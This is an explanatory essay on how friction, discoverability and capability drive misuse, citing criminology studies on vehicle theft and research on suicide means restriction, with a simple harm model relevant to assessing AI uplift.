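# Convenience, Discoverability and Capability as Causes of Misuse

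## What does it mean to say that convenience drives misuse?

Misuse is the deliberate use of a tool to cause harm. Most useful tools can be misused. For example, people commit fraud by telephone and use cars as weapons. The amount of misuse depends on how many people want to do harm, but also on the tool's power, meaning what a person can do with it, and on how readily people can find and use it. These two properties of a tool are easy to confuse. A rifle in a locked armoury is powerful but hard to get, while a kitchen knife is much less powerful but available in nearly every home.

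Public debate about dangerous technology usually concerns what it makes possible. Governments and AI companies, for example, ask what a new AI model would let people do that they could not do before. An older line of research puts more weight on convenience. On this view, most people who might do harm have a passing motive and limited patience, so much of the harm happens because the means are easy to use. A modest obstacle can then prevent a surprising amount of harm, even if a persistent person could get past it. Researchers have studied this idea for about fifty years, at first mostly in connection with theft, suicide and guns, and later with illegal online markets and extremist material online.

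The two views imply different precautions. If misuse depends mainly on how powerful the tool is, the main worry is a determined person who gets a better one, and little short of withholding it will help. If convenience matters more, the main worry is a large number of weakly motivated people, and a delay or an identity check might prevent more misuse than such a weak barrier seems likely to. There is no obvious reason to expect the same answer for motorcycle theft and biological weapons, and some of the disagreement disappears once the claims are stated precisely.

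### The terms

Convenience means low friction, where friction is the time, money, effort, delay or exposure that a harmful act involves before it succeeds. Moving razor blades behind a supermarket counter adds friction to stealing them, because a thief then has to deal with staff. Capability is what a tool, or a person using it, can achieve once someone has made the effort. Bolt cutters can cut a bicycle lock that kitchen scissors can't, however long the thief tries.

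Discoverability is how likely a person with a motive is to learn that a means exists and where to find it. A spare key under a flowerpot opens the door and takes seconds to use, but it helps only a burglar who knows or guesses that it is there.

Two more terms describe what people do when something stops them. Substitution is switching to another method, as when a commuter takes the bus because the railway is closed. Displacement is moving the same activity to another place, site or platform, as when a café owner turns smokers out of one doorway and they gather in the next. Criminologists tend to use "displacement" for both, which causes some confusion. The distinction matters because a measure achieves very little if it only moves harm elsewhere, but may achieve a lot if it pushes people towards a less harmful method.

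Uplift is how much more harm a person could do with an AI model than with what was available without it. The same comparison applies to harmless tools. A recipe app adds a good deal to what a cook without recipes can make, but little if the cook already has the same recipes in books. The cook with the books may still make more elaborate dinners with the app, because looking things up is quicker. Whether that counts as uplift depends on what "could" means, and the dispute over convenience is largely about that.

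### Opportunity as a cause of crime

For much of the twentieth century, criminologists explained crime by the criminal's upbringing, personality, poverty or bad company. Edwin Sutherland, whom many regard as the father of criminology, wrote in a 1947 textbook that perhaps the least important effect of a situation was to provide an opportunity for crime. The criminologist Ronald Clarke spent decades arguing the opposite. Clarke notes in a 2012 retrospective that Sutherland later changed his mind in a paper but never published it.

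The British challenge to this orthodoxy came from inside the Home Office, where Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues argued in *Crime As Opportunity* (1976) that their discipline had neglected physical opportunity. They drew on a 1928 American study in which researchers gave some 11,000 children chances to cheat, steal and lie. Very few were honest throughout, and those who were dishonest in one setting were often honest in another that differed only slightly. They also pointed to suicides in Birmingham, which fell after the household gas supply became less toxic. This is an early example of means restriction, which aims to prevent suicide by making a method less available or less lethal. Both examples reflected a principle they took from earlier writers, an "economy of effort". People give up many things they want once those things become too much trouble, and there is no obvious reason why crime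 should be different.

Three years later Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, working in the United States, published what became known as routine activity theory. It holds that a predatory crime occurs only when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone whose presence would deter the offender. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of offenders and what they want stay the same. Felson and Clarke (1998) use the theory in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* to explain why burglary became more common on both sides of the Atlantic in the 1960s and 1970s. More homes were empty during the day as women took full-time jobs, and the things worth stealing got lighter. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television on sale that year.

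Felson and Clarke name four features that affect an object's risk of theft: its value to the thief, its inertia (roughly, how hard it is to carry off), its visibility and the ease of access to it. Inertia and difficult access are forms of friction, and visibility is close to discoverability. They leave out the thief's skill, which is reasonable for televisions but less so for safes, because opening a safe can take skill.

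Critics replied that if some people are set on crime, opportunity determines only when and where they commit it, and removing one opportunity sends them to another. Clarke accepts that the critics were right to ask whether crime would just move. If opportunity is a cause, reducing it should reduce crime, not just shift it to another time or place.

The first data were mixed. From 1971 every new car in Britain came with a steering-column lock, and thieves took fewer new cars but more of the old ones that had no lock. West Germany required locks on cars of every age, and car theft there fell at once and stayed down. Opponents of Clarke and his colleagues saw evidence for both sides. Clarke and his colleagues saw no conflict between the two results, because a thief in Britain could find an unprotected car further along the same street and a thief in West Germany could not.

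Mayhew and colleagues had already suggested in their 1976 study that if the residents of a rich suburb install burglar alarms, burglars may learn to disable them or may pick houses without them. They are much less likely to take up bank raids, which need a team, or street robbery, which means confronting the victim. How much crime moves should therefore depend on whether a nearby alternative serves the same purpose with about the same effort and risk. The argument lacked a case in which a trivial obstacle covered every target at once and there were good records of the likely alternatives.

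### The West German helmet law

Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, studied what happened to theft when West Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets. The law was meant to improve road safety, but it also made thieves who had not brought a helmet conspicuous, because they would be riding bareheaded.

In January 1976 West Germany required helmets on motorcycles capable of more than 40 miles per hour, and in July 1978 it extended the requirement to machines capable of more than 25, but neither rule carried a penalty. It introduced on-the-spot fines in August 1980 and extended the law to the slowest mopeds in October 1985. Police records from 1972 to 1986 show no effect on theft from either of the rules without a penalty. After the fines began, theft fell year after year, and by 1986 the rate per thousand registered machines was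 less than 40% of its 1980 level. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the slow pace of the decline to tightening enforcement and growing awareness of the rule. The delay before 1980 fits their explanation fairly well, since a rider without a helmet draws no attention when there is no fine for riding without one.

They considered other explanations. The number of juveniles was falling, which might have reduced motorcycle theft, but juveniles commit many kinds of theft, and all other theft rose by 21% between 1980 and 1986. Motorcycle owners might have become more careful, though car owners evidently had not. More people might have owned motorcycles, leaving fewer with a reason to steal one, but registrations did not increase after 1980.

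Then they looked for the missing thefts elsewhere. People steal motorcycles to sell, to keep, to joyride, or to get home when the buses have stopped. A professional who steals to sell can buy a helmet as a tool of the trade, so the law should mostly have hit the joyriders and the stranded. Their obvious alternatives were cars and, for mopeds and short trips, bicycles. Felson and Clarke reprint the annual totals, from which these are three years:

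| Thefts in West Germany | 1980 | 1983 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles and mopeds | 153,153 | 118,550 | 54,208 |
| Cars | 64,131 | 82,211 | 70,245 |
| Bicycles | 358,865 | 415,398 | 301,890 |

Over the whole period, annual motorcycle thefts fell by about 99,000 and annual car thefts rose by about 6,000. Even if would-be motorcycle thieves committed all the extra car thefts, those would equal about 6% of the fall in motorcycle thefts. Car theft had also grown by a similar amount over the seven years before the fines.

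The later figures are evidence against the idea that thieves switched from motorcycles to cars. By 1983 motorcycle thefts had dropped by about 35,000 and car thefts had risen by 18,000, which could suggest that half of the thefts had moved to cars, but in the second half of the period motorcycle thefts fell by another 64,000 and car thefts fell as well. Bicycle thefts are harder to interpret. Recorded thefts jumped by 95,000 between 1980 and 1982, about five times the drop in motorcycle thefts over the same two years, so substitution cannot account for most of the jump. The later decline may be partly because household insurers stopped covering bicycles around 1983 or 1984, which gave owners less reason to report a loss, and partly because locks improved.

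Evidence from other places gives some support. In London, thefts fell by 24%, from 5,280 to 3,997, in the year after Britain's helmet law of June 1973. In a Dutch survey, the share of people reporting a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0% in 1974 to 6.4% in 1975, the year the Netherlands brought in its law. Natarajan and Clarke (1994), in *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India*, also report a reduction there.

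The German case is useful because the law changed so little for thieves. A thief in 1986 could start and ride a motorcycle as well as a thief in 1980, and anybody could buy a helmet. Thieves now had to plan ahead and bring one, or be willing to stand out by riding without it, and that seems to have been enough to prevent well over half of the thefts. However, nobody asked the thieves, and German police figures did not separate joyrides from thefts for resale, so the claim that casual thieves were the ones who dropped out is an inference from the size of the fall.

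Broader evidence is consistent with the helmet example. Clarke cites a 2009 review of 102 studies of measures that reduce opportunity. It found no displacement in 68 of them and complete displacement in none. In 39, the benefit spread beyond the places or targets covered. These numbers should be read with caution, because supporters of the approach carried out many of the evaluations and researchers can detect only the displacement they think to look for. Still, tests have consistently failed to support the old assumption that thwarted offenders always find another outlet.

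A small case from the London Underground involves capability as well as convenience. Passengers had been cheating ticket machines with fake 50p coins, which any schoolboy could make by wrapping a smaller coin in silver foil. After staff modified the machines to reject them, fake pound coins appeared, and officials concluded that the problem had moved and got worse. But the fake pounds took metalworking skill and equipment to make, and they appeared in stations where the foil coins had not been a problem. They also never exceeded 3,500 a month, whereas the foil coins had reached nearly 95,000. By Felson and Clarke's figures, the foil coins had cost the Underground more than thirteen times as much in face value. They did more damage because they were easier to make, so many more people were willing to use them.

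### Drawing attention to what is already public

The helmet law deterred people who already knew that motorcycles could be stolen. Many other harmful methods are unknown to most people with a motive to use them, so the first obstacle is learning that they exist. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogues the ways in which true information can lead to harm. Some information is dangerous in its details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and sometimes the idea alone is enough for a person who can work out the rest. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to a potent idea or data increases risk, even though it is already "known".

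An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, most of them ineffective, to find those worth pursuing. Anyone who points out the effective ones does part of that search for them, even if the details were already in a library. Bostrom concludes that it is a mistake to treat further discussion of a public idea as harmless. He adds that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary can infer from an attempt at concealment that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

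Bostrom classified these hazards but did not try to measure them. A wave of car thefts in the United States gives some idea of how large they can be. Most Kia and Hyundai cars built for the American market between 2011 and 2021 lacked an engine immobiliser, the device that stops an engine from starting unless the right key is close by. Thieves could start them with a couple of household objects. Some people in a few cities worked this out, including a loose group of teenagers in Milwaukee who filmed themselves doing it. In June 2022, their videos suddenly became popular across the country.

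Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other makes in 60 large cities, leaving out Milwaukee and two others where the trick had already spread. Before June 2022 the two rose and fell together. Over the following 15 months, thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose from roughly 10 a month in a typical city to 75. The rise was about 55% larger in cities whose residents had more Facebook friendships with people around Milwaukee, as one would expect if the videos were responsible and spread through social ties. Rollins found no offsetting fall in thefts of other cars or in other kinds of crime.

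The cars had been on the road for up to eleven years with the same flaw, but many more people learned about it in June 2022. The episode only partly demonstrates discoverability, because the videos also taught the technique and supplied a motive, since a theft on film could win an audience. Rollins describes the result as a spread of criminal skills, which is closer to capability. Arrests for vehicle theft rose most among people of 25 and under in the better-connected cities, and did not rise among those aged 31 to 35. Awareness, skill and motive all increased in the same month, and we cannot tell from the data how much each contributed.

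### A simple model

It helps to write the pieces down separately. Suppose that the harm from some means is

H = N × d × S(c) × p × s

where

- N is the number of people with a motive;
- d is the share of them who know of the means, which is its discoverability;
- c is the friction of an attempt, in hours, with money and exposure converted into time at some rate;
- S(c) is the share of informed people who would spend at least c;
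- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- s is the severity of one success.

Capability enters through p and s. S(c) depends on people's willingness to spend effort, meaning the most time or trouble a person will accept before giving up a harmful act. If we assume for simplicity that willingness follows an exponential distribution with mean m, then S(c) = e^(−c/m), and the same proportion of the remaining people give up in each further hour. With a mean of one hour, 37% of people would continue for an hour, 14% for two and 5% for three.

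In an invented example (case A), a million casual offenders have a motive, 10% of them know of the means, they are willing to spend an hour on average, and half of all attempts succeed. If an attempt takes three hours, about 5,000 of the 100,000 informed people try it and about 2,490 succeed. If someone then builds a version that takes six minutes but is otherwise no better, about 90% of informed people are willing to spend the time, and successes rise 18-fold to about 45,200. Making every attempt at the original three-hour method succeed would only have doubled successes to about 4,980.

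In case B, a hundred determined people all know of the means. They are willing to spend 1,000 hours on average, the project takes 300, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. About 74 of them make the attempt, so the expected number of successes is 0.074. An obstacle that adds 100 hours lowers the expected number by about 10%. A tool that raises the chance of success to one in a hundred multiplies the expected number by ten.

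The difference comes from how much room each factor has left. No probability can exceed one and no effort can fall below zero, so each factor has a largest possible effect:

| | Case A: casual crowd | Case B: determined few |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes at the start | 2,490 | 0.074 |
| Remove all effort | × 20 | × 1.35 |
| Inform everyone | × 10 | no change |
| Make every attempt succeed | × 2 | × 1,000 |

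Taking logarithms of the formula shows that, for small changes, a 1% cut in effort raises harm by c/m per cent, while a 1% rise in the chance of success raises it by 1%. Harm is therefore more sensitive to effort than to capability when the act takes more effort than the average person with a motive is willing to make, as in case A, where c/m is 3. It is more sensitive to capability when the act takes less effort than that, as in case B, where c/m is 0.3.

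Whether convenience or capability matters more can therefore differ between two groups of people looking at the same tool. The group with more successes doesn't necessarily deserve more concern, because harm also depends on how severe each success is. At the starting values, one success in case B would have to be about 34,000 times as severe as one in case A for the two to do equal harm. That ratio is plausible when case A is a stolen motorcycle and case B is an epidemic.

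The same formula can be applied loosely to the German figures. If friction was the only thing that changed, the fall from 153,153 thefts to 54,208 means that enforcing the helmet rule added about as much trouble as the average motorcycle thief was willing to take. That seems plausible for a thief who wants a ride home.

These results depend heavily on the exponential assumption, however, which overstates the effect of friction. With that assumption, adding ten hours to the three-hour act in case A cuts successes from 2,490 to about 0.1, which is implausible because real crowds contain a few stubborn people. If 1% of the informed 100,000 have a mean willingness of 100 hours instead of one, successes start at about 2,950, and the same ten hours cut them to about 440. That is still an 85% reduction, but nearly all who remain are from the stubborn 1%, and they may well be more skilled or more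 dangerous than the people who gave up.

The formula also covers only one means of doing harm. If some of the people who give up on that means switch to another, the harm they do with it must be subtracted from the benefit. This correction seems to have been small for German motorcycles and large for British steering locks, and it can't be calculated in advance.

### Telling the causes apart

The clearest evidence comes from cases where one factor changes and the others don't. A new delay or fee tests the effect of friction if the tool stays exactly as powerful, and the helmet law was nearly such a test. Testing capability would require a tool that starts working better or worse but stays just as easy to get and try.

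From February 2023, Kia and Hyundai offered owners free software that stops the engine from starting without the key. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an American insurance research body, compared cars with and without it. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), published by the affiliated Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that upgraded cars had 64% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle but 61% more vandalism claims, for broken windows and damaged steering columns. Thieves were apparently still breaking in and then failing to drive away, despite a window sticker meant to deter them. A later bulletin, HLDI (2025), again found fewer theft claims and more vandalism. Owners who got the upgrade may differ from those who did not, and the insurers are presuming, though naturally enough, that the extra vandalism came from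 failed thefts. In the model's terms, p fell sharply but the number of attempts did not.

Counting attempts is therefore very useful for finding out what limits harm. When friction or ignorance limits it, there are few attempts and a fair share succeed, whereas when a lack of capability limits it, there are many attempts and most fail. Statistics on completed crimes don't separate these cases. The same reasoning could help an assessor ask what a safeguard on an AI model, such as a refusal or an account ban, takes away from the people it stops.

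The timing of misuse and the people involved also help identify its cause. If capability is the cause, harm should rise soon after a method first works. If harm rises only much later, when someone packages or publicises the method, that suggests the capability already existed and something else was missing. And if most of the newcomers have no skill and no record of trying, but could have done the same thing earlier with an afternoon's work, then convenience explains why they started.

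Greater capability often lowers effort as well, which complicates all of these tests. A better tool tends to do some of the user's work, as AI agents do when they carry out long tasks on their own. If it replaces a skill that took months to learn, it may seem to give novices a new ability, but it only saves time for those who would have learned the skill anyway. Even a pure gain in reliability saves effort, because friction includes failed attempts. In case A, each attempt takes three hours and half of them succeed, so a person who keeps trying needs six hours on average for one success. If every attempt succeeded, the average would be three. Anyone who attributes a rise in harm to capability therefore has to measure the hours people spent as well as what they managed to do.

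## What happens to suicide deaths when a method becomes harder to reach?

Suicide is a hard test of the idea that convenience matters, because many people assume that someone who wants to die will find another place or method if one is blocked. Ronald Clarke began studying it in the 1980s for that reason, according to Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators*. Clarke and Pat Mayhew argued that if access affects whether such a deeply motivated act happens, it probably affects most crimes too, since the motives behind them are usually weaker. The comparison with crime should stop there, because a suicidal person is in distress and needs help.

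Anyone having thoughts of suicide can talk to someone at any hour by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

### Why access could matter

A suicidal crisis is often short, and many people in crisis have a particular method in mind. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that restricting that method may delay an attempt until the period of high risk has passed. The length of the crisis then limits how much effort a person will make. If the acute danger lasts an hour, an obstacle that takes two hours to overcome may do as much good as one that takes a week.

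Yip, Caine and colleagues (2012), in *Means restriction for suicide prevention*, conclude that many people do not switch to another method when one becomes harder to reach, and that those who do tend to use less lethal means. Restricting a method can therefore save lives even if it prevents no attempts, because more people survive their attempts.

The best-known evidence that suicidal crises pass comes from the Golden Gate Bridge. In 1978 Richard Seiden published a follow-up study of 515 people who had gone to the bridge between 1937 and 1971 intending to die but were persuaded not to. Branch reports in *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore* (2026) that 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The other 6%, about 30 people, had died by suicide or from other unnatural causes.

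Seiden's study is weaker evidence for barriers than it may seem. Everyone in it was stopped by another person, and a fence provides no such contact. People who can be persuaded may also be less set on dying than those nobody reaches in time. The follow-up period also varied, from decades for people stopped in the 1930s to only a few years for those stopped in 1971, who had less time to make another attempt before Seiden published.

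Six percent is also a substantial share. Harvard School of Public Health's *Attempters' Longterm Survival* reports that 5% to 11% of people treated in hospital for an attempt later die by suicide, compared with about 1 in 10,000 of the general public each year. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed 100 patients in Helsinki from 1963 and found that suicides among them continued for almost four decades, so the risk can return after the acute crisis passes. Still, about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, which would be surprising if people who were prevented once always found another way.

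The broadest assessment of whether restriction reduces deaths across a whole population is by Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025). In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, they examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies in 32 countries. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, usually because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed their reasons for excluding each study. Some of these reviews predate the main registry for such plans, so the rating partly reflects newer standards. A more basic weakness is that most of the 179 studies are observational, meaning researchers compared deaths before and after a change they did not control.

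The measures in these reviews work in two ways. Detoxifying gas or banning the most toxic pesticides makes an attempt less likely to kill, which is close to reducing capability. Barriers, smaller packs of medicine and locked storage mainly add friction, because the method stays just as lethal but is harder to reach.

### When a common method becomes less lethal

British households once cooked and heated with gas that contained carbon monoxide. From 1958 the industry gradually removed it, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept increasing in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

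According to the counts that Lester takes from Clarke and Mayhew, gas suicides fell from 2,637 in 1958 to eight in 1977, while suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. Substitution cancelled at most 48% of the fall, and that much only if everyone in the increase would otherwise have used gas.

But much of the increase came too early to be substitution. Between 1958 and 1963, suicides by other methods rose by about 770, to roughly 3,430, while gas suicides fell by only about 350 and still made up 40% of the total. Most of the decline in gas suicides came after 1963. From then until 1975, suicides by other methods rose by no more than about 270, or some 12% of the fall in gas suicides over the same period.

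Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. Kreitman considered changes in how officials classified deaths as a possible explanation, and doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary agencies could have produced the pattern. Suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups markedly. According to Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, substitution of other methods in England and Wales was clearest among women and younger men. A fall in the national total can therefore hide groups that benefited much less.

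Several other countries detoxified their gas and saw their total suicide rates go up. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, collected rates from before and after, over periods of roughly eight to 13 years. Their figures imply these changes in annual deaths per 100,000 people:

| | Gas as a share of suicides before | Change in gas suicides | Change in other suicides | Change in all suicides |
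|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 43% | −8.65 | +0.65 | −8.00 |
| Scotland | 46% | −4.00 | +3.06 | −0.94 |
| Netherlands | 21% | −1.36 | +3.42 | +2.06 |
| West Germany | 12% | −2.17 | +4.47 | +2.30 |
| Belgium | 4% | −0.61 | +5.93 | +5.32 |
| Switzerland | 16% | −1.88 | −2.17 | −4.05 |

Each gas suicide prevented can lead to at most one suicide by another method. In Belgium, suicides by other methods rose by nearly ten times as much as gas suicides fell, so substitution explains at most about a tenth of the rise. Most of the rise in the Netherlands and West Germany must also have had another cause. Clarke and Mayhew argued in 1989 that suicide was already increasing in Scotland and the Netherlands, and that this increase hid the benefit of safer gas. Lim and colleagues likewise attribute changes in suicides by other methods to historical trends.

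The evidence of substitution in Scotland is harder to dismiss, since suicides by other methods there rose by about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides. Statistical tests have not settled whether substitution occurred. Lester found signs of it in the Netherlands but, with a colleague, none in Scotland, which is roughly the reverse of what the totals suggest. Steeg and colleagues note that suicides by other methods rose in eight of 13 countries after gas was detoxified. They conclude that some substitution took place, which seems right, though there is no good way to tell how much.

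The effect of restricting a method is also hard to detect among other changes in the suicide rate. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* summarises the studies that Lim and colleagues reviewed. After a poison was restricted, suicides by that poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, but suicides by any method fell by a median of only 0.09. The middle half of the overall changes ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65. Restricting a method that accounts for 4% of suicides can have only a small effect on a national rate that is changing by a third for other reasons.

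Pesticides accounted for a much larger share of suicides in Sri Lanka. *Prospective policy analysis* reports that in 1995 the country had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 per 100,000, and that pesticides caused 60% to 80% of the deaths. The government restricted the most toxic products in stages, and by 2005 the rate was 24. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly because of these restrictions. That estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without them, but researchers in the studies reviewed by Lim and colleagues judged that trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war were unlikely to explain the fall.

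Between 2008 and 2011 Sri Lanka phased out three more highly toxic pesticides. Knipe and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to compare suicide rates in the following years with the earlier trend. From 2011 to 2015 pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. In 2015 there were about 940 fewer pesticide suicides (margin of error about 570 to 1,390) than expected from the earlier trend.

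Hospital records help explain how the bans worked. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 patients treated for self-poisoning at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. Before the bans, 45.5% had taken a pesticide, and 10.9% of those patients died. Afterwards, 27.5% had taken one, and 3.9% of them died. The share who had taken medicines rose from 23% to 46%. Many people had apparently switched from pesticides to something else, but the share of all self-poisoning patients who died fell from 6.5% to 1.7%.

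Noghrehchi and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for trends, the bans cut pesticides' share of admissions by 18% and the death rate among pesticide patients by 67%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the lower death rate. The hospital figures omit people who died before reaching a hospital, but the police figures include them and also show a large fall.

From 2015, Sri Lanka banned four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to self-poisoning, which created something close to a control experiment. These bans also made familiar products harder to get, but pesticide poisonings did not become a smaller share of admissions. The death rate among pesticide patients rose, possibly because some people used a more toxic product instead. The hospitals were recruiting fewer patients by then, so this increase is less certain than the earlier fall. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access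 to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes a similar pattern in Western Samoa, where suicides rose after a toxic pesticide arrived and fell after a ban, but suicide attempts did not follow the same course.

The wider evidence on pesticide bans is fairly strong. Steeg and colleagues rate a review by Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides*, as high quality. In the review's stronger studies, some of which accounted for earlier trends, bans reduced pesticide suicides by 28% to 61% and all suicides by 7% to 45%. People generally did not switch to other methods, but suicides by other methods increased in India and, over a longer period, in Taiwan.

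Bans also did better than licences, which restrict who may buy a product but leave it in use. Lim and colleagues report mixed results for licensing. After Britain required a licence for one pesticide in 1972, annual suicides with it rose from between five and ten to 30 within about five years. Finland introduced a licence for a different pesticide in 1960, and suicides with it had fallen by about four-fifths by 1973. Licences may have done worse than bans partly because they do little to protect people who live with a licensed farmer.

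This evidence can support either capability or convenience, depending on whether one looks at the tool or the person. British gas was as easy to use after the change as before, but it no longer killed, so the tool had lost a capability. Someone determined to die could still have used another lethal method, but people had lost one that took almost no effort and was already in the home. Clarke and Mayhew interpret the British figures this way, arguing that people choose suicide when their moral restraints are weak and they have access to a means that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Repugnance is a kind of friction that can't be measured in hours or money.

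### Barriers, pack sizes and locked boxes

Barriers at bridges and cliffs make the drop harder to reach without making it less dangerous. Steeg and colleagues found large effects. In the best review, which pooled 12 studies, deaths at the sites after the barriers went up were 9% of what they had been before (rate ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27), though results varied a good deal from site to site.

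The ten reviews of such measures draw on only 22 studies between them and cite many of the same ones, so they provide less confirmation than ten independent reviews would. Authorities may also be more likely to build a barrier after several years with unusually many deaths, when deaths might have fallen somewhat anyway. That could explain part of a reduction, but it is very unlikely to explain one as large as 91%.

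The evidence on displacement is less clear. One review that Steeg and colleagues cite pooled seven studies and estimated a 46% rise in deaths at other sites, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%. Another review found a 44% increase at nearby sites and an 86% fall where the barriers stood. Far fewer people had been dying at the nearby sites, so the increase there offset only a small part of the fall. Railway platforms with screen doors also had fewer deaths, with no sign of displacement to other stations, though few studies have examined them.

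The Golden Gate Bridge now has a barrier too, a steel net below the walkways on both sides. In *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025) used monthly reports from the bridge authority. Suicides averaged 2.48 a month from January 2000 to July 2018, 1.83 during construction and 0.67 in 2024, the first year after completion, which was 73% lower than in the first period. Eight people died in 2024 and four in 2025, according to Branch, compared with about 30 a year before the net.

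Some of the decline may have had other causes. Suicides at the bridge peaked in 2013, before construction began, and Shin and colleagues could not adjust for wider trends or for the pandemic. They also had no data on whether people died elsewhere or by other methods, so their study cannot settle opponents' claims that the net would do little for San Francisco's overall suicide rate and that the money would be better spent on mental health services. A study of one bridge would need records for a whole region to do that. Shin and colleagues cite a Melbourne study that found that a barrier on a single bridge reduced suicides by the same method across the state of Victoria.

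A death at the bridge is still physically possible with the net in place. Shin and colleagues suggest that the net deters people partly because they expect to be hurt and because it changes what they had imagined would happen. If so, it works mainly as friction.

Interventions by staff, police and passers-by suggest that many people in crisis still go there. Branch reports 94 successful interventions in 2025 and describes this as about half the average before the net. The 2025 figure is about half the rate during construction, but Shin and colleagues' figures work out to about 99 a year between 2000 and mid-2018. Compared with that longer period, interventions have hardly fallen, while deaths are down by nearly nine-tenths. The number of interventions also depends on how many staff are watching, so it is only a rough guide to how many people come.

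Limits on the size of medicine packs are a much smaller obstacle. In 1998 Britain reduced the amount of paracetamol, a common painkiller, that shops could sell in one pack. Steeg and colleagues report that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by between 11% and 31% in five of six early studies. Early studies followed deaths for only a year or two and had mixed results, but later studies linked the limits to fewer deaths. Lim and colleagues report 149 paracetamol suicides in England and Wales in 1997 and 69 in 2009, while suicides by other methods barely changed. The limits do more than add friction, because a smaller supply in the home also makes an impulsive overdose less likely to be fatal.

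One of the most disappointing results in this field came from a randomized trial, the field's strongest study design. The World Health Organization and the pesticide industry had promoted locked storage to prevent pesticide poisoning, and pilot studies had found that farmers liked it. *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in rural Sri Lanka that randomly assigned 180 villages, half to receive lockable containers and half to carry on as usual. More than 53,000 households took part, and the researchers distributed 20,457 containers.

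Over three years there were 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning among people aged 14 or over in the villages with containers, and 641 in the others. Adjusted for population and earlier poisoning rates, the rate ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). The containers may therefore have reduced poisonings by up to about 20%, but a larger reduction is unlikely. Deaths from self-harm by all methods were slightly more common in the villages with containers, 82 against 67, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

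The containers were no more effective in the first year, when more households were probably using them, so declining use doesn't seem to explain the result. By the end, 53% of surveyed households in the villages given containers said they locked pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% in the other villages. Pearson and colleagues point out that families have to keep locking pesticides away and hiding the key for years. A household member may well know where the key is, and local shops sell pesticides too. For many of the people at risk, the lock may have delayed access by only a minute or two.

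The trial is good evidence against household lockers, but it doesn't show that friction is useless. A bridge barrier is always in place for everyone who comes, and nobody has to remember to use it. A locked box adds friction only if someone else in the house locks it, and only for people without the key. Licences have a similar weakness. The trial is also a reason for some caution about the observational studies, because locked storage looked promising until it was tested in a randomised trial, and nobody has run one on bridges.

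Lethality does not always matter more than friction. Barriers produced some of the largest percentage reductions in deaths in these studies, but each barrier protects only one place. Gas detoxification and pesticide bans covered whole countries, so they could change the national suicide rate where the method had caused a large share of deaths. Barriers would be needed at a great many sites to do the same.

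### Knowing about a method

A person in crisis can use only a method that comes to mind. Yip and colleagues consider how news reports and less formal media affect which method a person chooses by spreading information about methods. A bridge can become known in this way as a place to die. Shin and colleagues expect the Golden Gate Bridge to lose some of that reputation as deaths there become rare, so that the idea occurs to fewer people. The bridge's manager would not tell Branch how anyone had got past the net, for fear of copycat attempts. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

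A 1991 American bestseller recommended two methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. To measure the book's effect, Marzuk and colleagues (1994), in a national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, compared deaths in the year of publication with those in the year before. Suicides by one method rose 31%, from 334 to 437. Suicides by the other, which was already much more common, rose 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change, and neither did the number by any other method.

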